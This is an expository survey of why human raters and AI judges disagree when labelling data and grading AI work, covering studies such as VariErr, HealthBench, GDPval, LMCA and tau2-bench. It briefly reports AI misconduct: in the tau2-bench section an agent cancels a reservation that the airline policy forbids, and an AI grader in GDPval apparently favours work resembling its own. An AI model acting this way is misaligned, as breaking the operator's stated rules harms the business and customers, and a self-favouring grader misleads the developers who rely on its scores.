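Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if no annotator who chose it still accepts their own reason for it. By that rule, entailment and contradiction are both errors here. If the other annotators decided instead, contradiction would count as an acceptable difference.

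Across the dataset, annotators confirmed 1,712 of their own 1,933 reasons, or 89%. The number of distinct labels on the 500 items fell from 878 to 749, so the annotators later judged about 15% of the labels to be errors. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.5. Mistakes therefore explain some of the disagreement on these items, but much of it remained after the annotators withdrew the labels they no longer believed in.

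Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after this step. It reached 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only the reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The second increase is weak evidence that the deleted labels were wrong, because removing whatever most other annotators reject will raise agreement even when the lone dissenter is right.

### Asking the same rater twice

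The second round of VariErr also shows whether people stand by their own earlier answers. A difference of opinion can explain why two people disagree, but not why one person answers the same question differently the second time.

Suppose two raters give the same answer to 74.5% of yes/no questions. If they disagree only because of random slips, like the 85%-accurate raters in World A, each rater who answers the questions again will also match their own earlier answers only 74.5% of the time. If they disagree only because they have different, stable tastes, each will repeat all their earlier answers. Real raters fall between these extremes. The further their agreement with themselves exceeds their agreement with others, the more of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

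A difference that persists when raters answer again can still be a mistake, since a rater who has misunderstood the instructions will misapply them both times. Raters can also contradict themselves without making a mistake, as those in World B would often do on a soup question. Self-contradiction therefore rules out a firm opinion as the cause of a difference, but does not prove an error.

In VariErr, annotators failed to confirm 11% of their own reasons. This is only a rough measure of noise, because by the time they checked, they had also read what the others wrote, and some may have been right to change their minds. A cleaner test would have annotators label the items again without seeing the others' answers.

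*From Ground Truth to Measurement* estimates how much items, raters and trials each contributed to errors in the VariErr data. It first counts any departure from the consensus label as an error. The estimated chance of an error is about 18% for a typical item and rater. It rises to 32% if the item is one standard deviation harder, 23% if the rater is one standard deviation more error-prone, and 22% if the trial is one standard deviation worse. The chance of an error therefore varied much more between items than between raters or trials.

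Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of such an error, though this result is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. They then repeated the analysis, counting a label as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it. By this definition, the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items than on the others. People who departed from the consensus on ambiguous items tended to stand by their labels, as one would expect if those items have more than one acceptable reading.

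The paper concludes that individual interpretations explain VariErr better than a single shared truth does. As evidence, it notes that some pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasons more often than their general strictness would predict. With four annotators, there are few pairs to compare. The paper also warns that two people may agree because both rely too heavily on words that the sentences share, or because they have the same expertise and the others lack it. In either case, one group of annotators could be wrong.

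*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared AI judges' ratings on several text-generation tasks and found that the same judge also gave inconsistent ratings. A developer can easily measure this noise by asking the model the same question many times, because its earlier answers don't affect later ones unless the developer includes them in the prompt.

### Why people prefer different answers

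Natural language inference at least resembles a task with right answers, but training on human feedback often relies on the looser question of which of two responses is better.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined every rater's individual answers in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses, and four people compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues called a pair divided if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples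 with high disagreement.

To find out why people disagreed about some pairs, the researchers read 100 such pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
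| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
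| Factual errors or faulty output | 14% | 24% |

With most of these causes, people can disagree without anyone being wrong. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and a reader might reasonably want either. For the request "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response describes the database software in the first person and the other offers a command prompt. The user could have meant either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors.

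The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses, whereas the VariErr annotators gave their own reasons as they worked. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa of about 0.59). They studied only pairs that divided the raters. AI responses often differ in length, so length differences may be almost as common among pairs on which all the raters agreed. Some raters who seemed to prefer the longer response may have missed an error in it.

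Errors are the cause of disagreement that most clearly points to weak judges. They appear in 14% of the pairs that raters disagreed on in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Even in these pairs, some raters may have overlooked the error while others noticed it and thought it unimportant.

### Letting raters accept more than one answer

Most rating tasks ask for a single answer, even when a rater thinks two are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters instead mark every answer they find reasonable, and calls these answers a *response set*. The paper shows that forcing raters to choose one can lead a developer to pick the wrong AI judge.

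An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, models how raters arrive at a single answer. It starts with each rater's stable view, meaning the answers they would consistently accept if they worked carefully. It then allows for lapses, in which a rater overlooks an acceptable answer or marks one they wouldn't stand by. Finally, it accounts for how raters who accept several answers choose between them.

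Suppose raters judge whether a comment is toxic, and some of them would accept both answers. A tenth of this group overlook "toxic" and mark only "not toxic". When the rest of the group have to choose one answer, a quarter of them choose "toxic".

| Answers a rater accepts | Stable views | After lapses | Forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 20% | 20% | All say "toxic" |
| Only "not toxic" | 40% | 44% | All say "not toxic" |
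| Both | 40% | 36% | 9% say "toxic", 27% say "not toxic" |

In total, 29% of raters answer "toxic" and 71% answer "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues write the calculation as

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* lists the shares of the stable views (20%, 40%, 40%), E is a table of how likely a lapse is to turn each view into another, and F is a table of how likely raters are to choose each of the answers they accept. O is the result, 29% and 71%.

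Only 29% of the single answers are "toxic", although 60% of careful raters would accept that label. Nobody can recover the 60% from the single answers alone, because the answers would look the same if 29% of raters accepted only "toxic", 71% accepted only "not toxic", and nobody made a mistake.

Suppose a website hides any comment that at least half of careful raters would accept calling toxic, and its developers are choosing between two AI judges. When asked repeatedly about the comment, Judge X answers "toxic" 29% of the time and never accepts both answers. That rate matches the people's single answers perfectly, but Judge X would leave the comment up. Judge Y accepts the same answers as the careful raters, in the same proportions, but always answers "toxic" when it accepts both and has to choose. It therefore answers "toxic" 60% of the time, so it appears to match people badly, yet it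 would correctly hide the comment. Developers who compare only single answers will choose Judge X.

In the final version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. In the worst case, the judge that did best in the usual comparison with single answers performed 31% worse than the one they chose using response sets. In the earlier version, they measured performance by how well a judge decides which outputs to filter out and how accurately it estimates the share of outputs with some property. On one task about the fluency of summaries, a standard comparison favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

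Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the existing datasets contained only single answers. They had to assume how often a person who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values based on how AI judges behaved, from 10% to 53% on the fluency task. The loss from choosing the wrong judge grew as this value rose. The experiments therefore show that the problem can be serious, but its size for real raters depends on how often they would accept a second answer.

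Developers may not need to re-annotate a whole dataset. Guerdan and colleagues estimate that developers who collect both a single answer and a response set for 100 items can choose a judge almost as well as if they had response sets for every item. A simpler remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters exactly when to use it.

Response sets show when a rater would accept two answers, but not whether the question has a right answer. A careful rater might mark both answers to a rice question and both answers to a soup question. The model's standard is also whatever careful raters consistently accept, so a misconception they share becomes part of the standard.

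### Treating doubt and disagreement separately

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, also distinguish between a person who is unsure and a group of people who are each sure of different answers. Their method gives every item an ambiguity score, which reflects how unsure individual raters are, and a disagreement score, which reflects how far apart their ratings are. If an item's ambiguity score is above a threshold, researchers gather more context for it. If its disagreement score is, a new group rates the item, discusses the differences and produces guidelines.

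They tried this on two tasks: rating how similar two words are in meaning and how toxic online comments are. Among the most ambiguous 10% of items, added context reduced ambiguity by 21% for the words and 26% for the comments. Among the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines from discussion reduced disagreement by 22% for the words and 11% for the comments.

Giving every item more context increased disagreement by 2% for the words and 3.5% for the comments, possibly because people who had been unsure formed firm but opposing opinions. In a simulation, matching the remedy to the item lowered both scores on average among the most uncertain items. The improvement was no longer statistically significant when Chen and Zhang included the items that needed no treatment.

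An experiment like this can provide evidence that researchers could not get from any number of extra votes. If raters become surer of a comment's meaning after reading the post it replies to, they had lacked information, and the remedy for a weak judge was the right one. A fall in disagreement after discussion is harder to interpret. New guidelines may correct a misunderstanding, or they may just have everyone use one acceptable definition of "toxic". Settling on one definition is useful for producing consistent labels, but it doesn't show that the other definition was wrong.

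### How an AI judge can hide a split

When a panel is divided, people reading the results can at least see that the answer is disputed. They may not see this when an AI judge gives one answer per item. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use *ambiguity collapse* to describe a language model settling on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even after a judge has chosen emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a particular remark is bad enough to count.

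In 2023 a school district in Iowa had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". It used ChatGPT to screen the whole catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. A group of librarians would probably have disagreed about some of the titles, and their disagreement would have shown where the law's wording was unclear, which a single yes or no from a model doesn't show.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often such collapse happens, but Zhang and colleagues report some numbers. They gave an AI judge the response pairs from MultiPref and allowed it to declare a tie. It named a winner on 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed on the better response and 73.8% of the pairs where they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, the judge named a winner less often when people disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%), but still did so on most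 pairs of both kinds. Whether the judge names a winner is therefore a weak sign of whether people would agree.

On divided pairs from MultiPref where one response complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the judge preferred the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then examined 50 prompts from WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, that one of their own models predicted would be the most divisive. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge favoured compliance every time. A model trained to refuse whenever some users would want it to will lose points on these prompts, and the score alone would make it look less capable, although it has only followed a different policy.

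The chosen reading can also become harder to question over time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that people reuse models' outputs as ground truth in benchmark datasets, so one model's interpretation becomes the standard for the next. A later judge who reads the term differently will then appear wrong. Adding AI judges may not help, because models often resolve an ambiguous term in the same way.

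### Mistakes that every rater shares

All these methods rely on differences, either between people's answers or between one person's answers at different times, so they cannot detect a mistake that everyone makes every time.

Suppose an inference item has the premise "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly" and the hypothesis "Some roses fade quickly". The right label is neutral, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. If every rater chose entailment, a hundred labels would show perfect agreement. The raters could all explain that roses are flowers, accept that explanation a month later, and approve of each other's explanations. If they could mark several labels, they would still mark only entailment. Judgment Sieve would find no doubt or disagreement, so it would leave the item alone.

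The item probably wouldn't even be in VariErr. VariErr took its 500 items from ChaosNLI, which chose SNLI and MNLI items on which the original raters had disagreed, so a sentence pair that had fooled all five original raters in the same way was not eligible. One person who thinks of tulips could show that the label is wrong, but unanimous ratings give nobody a reason to look for that person.

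## How far experts agree when they grade AI work

Grading a treatment plan or a company valuation takes professional training, unlike judging a pair of sentences about roses, which anyone who reads English can attempt. Developers therefore pay physicians, lawyers and financial analysts to grade the professional work of AI systems. Because this is slow and expensive, they usually also test an AI grader by comparing how closely it agrees with the experts to how closely the experts agree with each other.

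### Physicians

HealthBench, released in 2025, is a benchmark of medical conversations. Graders decide whether a model's response meets a written criterion, such as referring an emergency or asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each a single response checked against a single criterion. Two physicians typically graded each case, and no case had more than five graders.

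The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They passed 77% of responses, and two graders who each passed 77% at random would disagree on about 35%, so their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is a little under 0.4. The AI grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Both rates of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, probably on a measure that gives fails as much weight as the more common passes.

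A few unusually strict or lenient physicians can't explain the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high in conversations that physicians had separately tagged as missing context or ambiguously phrased, but no higher than usual in those tagged as involving unsettled medicine. This may be because a physician can tell whether a response mentions that the evidence is mixed without knowing which side is right.

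Even a more skilled physician could not have checked some of these verdicts without the patient's missing history. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell from the data how much of the remaining variation came from slips and how much from considered differences of opinion.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, had two physicians grade 911 items. Their kappa was 0.51, and they agreed at 0.76 on balanced F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives passes and fails equal weight. After the disagreements were reviewed, the final labels matched one physician at 0.86 and the other at 0.90, so here too a grader can match the final labels more closely than two people match each other.

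### Professionals in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks such as financial forecasts, engineering designs and legal documents from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared an AI model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and three experts graded each piece of AI work.

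A grader's verdict counts as 1 if they prefer the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their verdicts, so they half agree if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%, while picking among the three verdicts at random would give 56%.

An AI grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. It did worse on the output of strong OpenAI models, possibly because it was biased towards work like its own. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, for example when it needed internet access. A person with a browser could have graded some of these tasks, so those were verifiable and the grader was too weak.

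The experts' disagreement with each other is harder to explain. They may have disagreed partly because they were judging style and layout as well as accuracy, and one expert may reasonably accept an ugly spreadsheet that another would send back. They may also have missed errors, because the tasks took professionals an average of seven hours to complete. Vague instructions were probably not the main cause, since graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified.

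*MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional multimedia tasks, applies the same agreement formula to a narrower question. Three domain experts marked each piece of work pass or fail on every checklist item. They agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and the AI grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. The grader wrongly failed some items because it read the code of an interactive product without running it, which is again a weakness in the judge.

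The contrast with GDPval suggests that much disagreement among graders comes from asking them for a single overall preference. Graders using a checklist don't have to weigh accuracy against layout, but whoever wrote the checklist already did so when choosing its items.

### Other professional benchmarks

Several other 2026 benchmarks compare AI graders with experts:

- *HealthAdminBench* (2026) covers healthcare administration.
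- *RECITE* (2026) covers revisions to the rules on who may join a clinical trial.
- *FinResearchBench II* (2026) and *ICBCBench* (2026) cover financial research reports.
- *FrontierFinance* (2026) covers longer financial tasks, such as building a financial model.

| Benchmark | Human graders | Experts with each other | AI grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HealthAdminBench* | 4 reviewers, 2 per item | 93.3% | 93.3% |
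| *RECITE* | 10 experts, mostly 1 per item | kappa 0.53 to 0.82 | kappa 0.69 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | 3 financial analysts per item | 81.1%, kappa 0.62 | 84.8%, kappa 0.69 |
| *ICBCBench* | Finance experts | correlation 0.64 | correlation 0.64 |
| *FrontierFinance* | Several graders and a lead expert | correlation 0.99 | correlation 0.63 |

In law, *LexRubric* (2026) had three legal experts score responses from six models to 50 tasks. An AI judge agreed with them on 79% of items on average, with a kappa of 0.59.

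FrontierFinance gives the clearest sign of a weak judge. Its human graders applied the scoring guide almost identically, so the guide was usable, but the AI judge agreed with them much less than they agreed with each other. Without the guide, the judge's correlation with the experts fell to 0.20.

### Why matching the experts does not show that a grader is right

The ICBCBench paper describes its AI judges as having reached the experts' "consensus ceiling". That is a fair description of the scores, but it doesn't show whether the judges or the experts were right.

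In HealthAdminBench, two reviewers checked each of 60 items and disagreed on four. The AI judge disagreed with 8 of the 120 individual reviews, which is the same rate, 6.7%. Four of those eight disagreements were unavoidable, because the judge had to disagree with one reviewer on each disputed item. The other four must come from two items on which both reviewers disagreed with the judge. The equal percentages hide these two items, which are the ones to investigate because either the judge or both reviewers were wrong.

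A grader can also match experts by sharing their mistakes. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, compared the 985 clinical criteria in the HealthBench Professional benchmark with medical guidelines. It found support for 881 but classed 28 as contradicted by the relevant guideline. A physician and an AI grader who both apply one of those 28 faithfully will agree, but if the guideline is right, they will both mark down a correct answer.

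The range of human agreement can also be too wide to be a useful test. In RECITE, any AI judge with a kappa between 0.53 and 0.82 would count as similar to an expert. The AI judge's kappa with the experts was 0.69 on a five-point scale, but only 0.29 when the verdict was yes or no.

Other comparisons favor the AI judge because they measure it against a group's combined view, which is easier to match than one person's. In *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial agents, the AI judge agreed with the human consensus on the quality of final answers at 0.72, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.57. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared an AI judge with the average of 16 experts and also found that it agreed with the average more than the experts agreed with each other.

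An even easier test is to show experts the AI's score and ask whether they accept it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders' independent scores correlated with the AI judge's at 0.54, close to the agreement among the graders themselves. After seeing the AI's scores, they called 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. Perhaps many different scores were reasonable, or perhaps the graders deferred to the score they were shown.

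### What a low ceiling means

When experts often disagree, their labels make it harder to tell good graders apart. If each expert is right 85% of the time, as in World A, a perfect grader matches an expert on 85% of yes/no items, and a grader that is right 95% of the time matches on 81.5%. The five-point difference in accuracy becomes a 3.5-point difference in agreement with the expert, so developers need more items to detect it.

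As the three invented worlds showed, low agreement between experts can result from weak judges or from questions that have no single right answer. GDPval's 70.8% agreement might rise if graders had a full day per comparison or a checklist like MKA's, or it might stay the same because professionals want different things. To find out, researchers have to give graders more time or a checklist.

### Rating philosophical arguments

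*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually careful attempt to measure the ceiling on expert agreement in philosophy, where the main questions have no answer key. It defines a *conceptual question* as one with no accessible ground truth and no accepted method of settling it, but on which people can make progress by weighing arguments. Raters for the dataset, called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), judge critiques of a position instead of deciding whether the position is true.

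One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what someone believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. The same raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to another critique, which says that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, gave the failed objection 0.9. Although philosophers still argue about the larger question, a reader can see from the explanation why the objection fails, so the AI was a weak judge here.

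Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

- **Centrality:** how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text contributes nothing.
- **Single issue:** whether it sticks to one objection.
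- **Overall:** how good it is, all things considered.

The overall score starts as strength multiplied by centrality, which raters then adjust for insight, clarity and errors. If strength and centrality are both 0.5, the product is 0.25, and a reader who had fully accepted the position should lower their confidence in it by a quarter. Raters often differ from one another in how they divide the credit between strength and centrality, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the product.

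To test the ratings, four researchers independently rated the same 52 critiques. A fifth rated 43 of them and a sixth rated 23. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, with instructions to change a score only for a reason, not because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between sets of ratings with a weighted average of the gaps between scores, where 0 means identical. The raters' first scores were between 0.08 and 0.13 from the group's final average, and their final scores were about 0.06 or 0.07 from it. GPT-5, the best model they tested, was 0.17 from it. This comparison slightly favors the human raters because their own final scores are part of the average.

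Emery Cooper, the main rater, also rechecked most of her scores before the discussion. This cut the distance between her scores and the later group average by more than a third, from 0.123 to 0.077. She had access to AI ratings during this check, but she thought they helped much less than the checking itself. Some of the noise in her first ratings therefore came from spending too little time on them, even though the questions were so open-ended.

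### How the ceilings of 85 and 91 arise

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, based on the agreement between raters, that a model giving the best possible ratings would score about 85 out of 100. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The highest achievable correlation is therefore about 0.85, rather than 1, because the human ratings are noisy.

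The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA with two other tests. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, for which Cooper and colleagues expect correct answers to score 100 or very nearly. ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent with each other, so 100 is possible there too. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and the others for 20% each, which gives the overall ceiling:

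0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score of any model in August 2026, at 73.6. Noisy ratings can't explain most of the gap between that score and 100, so models still had room to improve.

### When most ratings come from one person

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The totals imply that at least 782 critiques, more than half, have only one rating.

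With Cooper as the only rater, the standard stays steady from one critique to the next. Her random errors lower every model's score, and the ceiling of 85 is meant to allow for them. But her settled opinions favor models that share them over models that reason just as well from other intuitions. A model that learned to predict her ratings could even score above 85 without being a better judge of arguments.

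One critique in the validation set shows how much a score can depend on who gives it. It responds to the position that poverty does not reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it. According to the critique, someone born without legs is as unfree as someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, which would be its gold label if no one else had rated it. Three other raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and the raters still disagreed about how convincing the example was after discussing it.

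Such cases seem to be uncommon. On the critiques that three other researchers also rated, their scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.14 to 0.16, while GPT-5's differed by 0.20 to 0.21. The ratings therefore reflect more than one person's taste. But the three researchers are Cooper's co-authors and may share her training and intuitions. Other raters might have produced different results, according to the 2025 paper.

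In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on the expert ratings. In one test, the untrained model gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the AI-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. After training, it scored none of them that high. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not simply memorised phrases. It may have learned to recognise bad arguments, or the kinds of argument that this expert dislikes. Ratings from philosophers outside the group would help show which it learned.

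### A worked diagnosis: customer-service agents

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares several ways of scoring the same work, so each fault can be looked for separately. AI agents handled 2,160 simulated requests from airline and retail customers in the tau2-bench benchmark. The agents could change bookings and orders in a database, and a written policy stated when they had to refuse. In one episode, an agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request even though the policy did not allow it, and the conversation ended politely.

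The benchmark's scorer marked this episode as failed because the final database did not match the stored correct result. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and passed the episode. Im also tried a simple rule that checks only whether the agent changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise.

Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing these verdicts, then resolved their disagreements. The table shows their initial agreement and how often each scorer matched their final labels. The scorers' figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

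| | Was the task handled correctly? | Did the agent comply with the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The two people, at first | 84.2%, kappa 0.69 | 65.0%, kappa 0.32 |
| Benchmark's own scorer | 81.8% | 65.3% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% |
| AI judge | 58.4% | 67.2% |
| AI judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% |

On task correctness, the AI judge was hardly better than always answering "yes". Human graders failed 43.2% of all episodes, and the judge wrongly passed about 92% of those, or 39.9% of the total. When it judged an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so random variation does not explain these errors.

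Several facts point to a weak judge rather than an uncheckable task. The two people usually agreed, which suggests that most episodes had an answer they could find. They worked from the policy, the conversation and the record of what the agent did, without seeing the benchmark's stored answer. The benchmark's scorer came much closer to their labels than the original judge did, but it had that stored answer, which a real airline would lack. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was given the full conversations but no stored answer, and it matched the human labels on 73.7% of episodes, against 60.4% for the original judge.

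On policy compliance, no scorer was more accurate than answering "yes" every time, which is right 68.8% of the time. The scorers may still have detected something, since one that was right on 65% of compliant episodes and 65% of non-compliant ones would provide real information and still be less accurate than the constant answer. But no scorer did well enough to show that the others were weak, and the people had trouble too.

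After their first attempt, the two annotators met to clarify the criterion. They decided to judge only the final state, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected it would count as compliant. When they labelled the episodes again, their agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa was still only 0.31. Both were now answering "compliant" more often, so more matches would be expected by chance.

These results have at least three possible explanations. The policy may have more than one reasonable reading, so some of the supposed errors may be acceptable answers. The annotators may have been weak judges of airline rules that an experienced agent would apply easily. Or the labels may be mostly right and all the automatic scorers poor. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy did not settle the question. It then caught all 11 episodes in which the annotators had confirmed a forbidden database change, but it also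 marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes they considered fully correct. It matched their policy labels only 46% of the time.

Im suggests checking each clause of the policy separately against the record of events, and setting aside the clauses that are open to interpretation. Two airline specialists could then apply one clause at a time to the same episodes. If they agreed with each other and could point to facts the first annotators had missed, weak judging would be the likely cause. If they agreed on every fact but disagreed about what the clause required, the airline would need to rewrite the clause.

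## Whether disagreement disappears when raters discuss it

The two people who labelled the customer-service episodes met to clarify what counted as following the airline's policy, but their agreement beyond chance did not improve afterwards. Other researchers have designed experiments around such discussions. They record each rater's independent answer, let raters who disagree exchange arguments, and then ask them to answer again.

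If a rater changes their answer after another points out a sentence they skipped, the original answer was probably a mistake, so the judge was weak. If the raters still disagree after sharing everything they know, an oversight is less likely, and the question is more likely to be indeterminate, or uncheckable in practice because nobody in the group has the evidence to settle it.

Discussion would resolve most of the disagreement in World A, where raters make occasional slips on questions with right answers. In World B, diners could discuss their tastes at length without finding a reason to change their minds about the salt. In World C, where raters guess about grains of rice, nobody has an argument to offer. Discussion may therefore help to tell World B from World C, as written reasons can.

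All this assumes that people change their minds for good reasons. They may instead give in because the other person is senior or stubborn, or has a third person's support. The *Delphi method*, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, is an early attempt to prevent this. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. A facilitator summarises the answers, removes what seems irrelevant and sends the summary to the experts, who reconsider their answers. The experts never deal with each other directly or learn who said what. The process repeats until everyone agrees or a fixed number of rounds is complete.

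### Crowdworkers on sarcasm and simple facts

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) kept Delphi's anonymity but let people read everything the others wrote. They recruited 316 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and compared two tasks.

In the sarcasm task, workers decided whether a product review was sarcastic. The researchers chose 40 short reviews on which five earlier labellers had split three to two. In the relation task, workers decided whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place, as "Pavarotti died in Modena" does. They saw an official definition of the relation, and 25 of the 40 sentences had a known correct answer.

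The work took place in four stages, an hour apart:

1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone and highlighted the evidence.
2. The system formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. They discussed the text in a chat, under pseudonyms such as "Joyful Joliot", and everyone had to give a reason.
3. After a second round of discussion, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable".
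4. The workers saw each other's final answers and explained why the disagreement had ended or continued.

A case counted as resolved only if every group member chose the same label from the original two. The analysis covered 308 groups, including 102 in which one member had dropped out, leaving one person on each side.

As expected, workers disagreed more often about sarcasm than about the relations, but their disagreements about sarcasm were no harder to resolve. The paper gives no resolution rate for either task, only a statistical comparison in which the sarcasm disagreements were slightly easier to resolve, by a margin that could be chance. Knowing that a task was subjective therefore did little to help predict whether a disagreement about it would last.

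The reasons workers gave for a disagreement better predicted whether the group resolved it. When everyone in a group attributed the disagreement to personal taste, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of what they were when nobody did. For vague definitions and for conflicting evidence in the text, the odds were a little under a quarter. This fits the logic of the design, but workers chose these reasons after the discussion, so a group may have called the case a matter of taste because it had failed to agree.

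Schaekermann and colleagues could measure accuracy only on the 25 sentences with known answers, since nobody knows which reviews were really sarcastic. Workers who had discussed a sentence scored significantly higher than workers did at the start. Two smaller groups showed no such improvement. One had 24 people who only reconsidered their answers, and the other had 26 who saw how others had answered but could not talk to them. The gain therefore seems to come from the arguments and not from reconsidering the answer. Part of it may come from the scoring, which left out any answer that a worker changed to "irresolvable", so changing a wrong answer to "irresolvable" would still have raised the average.

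Groups sometimes agreed on the wrong label, and they were more likely to do so when they thought a case called for more expertise. Weak judges can persuade each other of a wrong answer, and an experimenter without the answer key would have counted these agreements as successes.

### Sleep recordings

Experts have more to tell each other than crowdworkers do. Sleep technologists divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second stretches and assign each to one of five sleep stages. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) had 36 experts do this in 12 panels of three, with one patient's recording per panel.

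The experts disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 stretches (44%). Each member of a panel then reviewed the disputed stretches once, in turn. They saw the others' labels and reasons under pseudonyms, and had to cite at least one rule from the written guidelines for every decision. After the three turns, 1,667 of the disputed stretches (37%) were still unresolved.

That figure probably overstates how often fully informed experts differ. The first reviewer saw the others' labels before anyone had written an argument and got no second turn, so had no chance to be persuaded by the third reviewer's argument.

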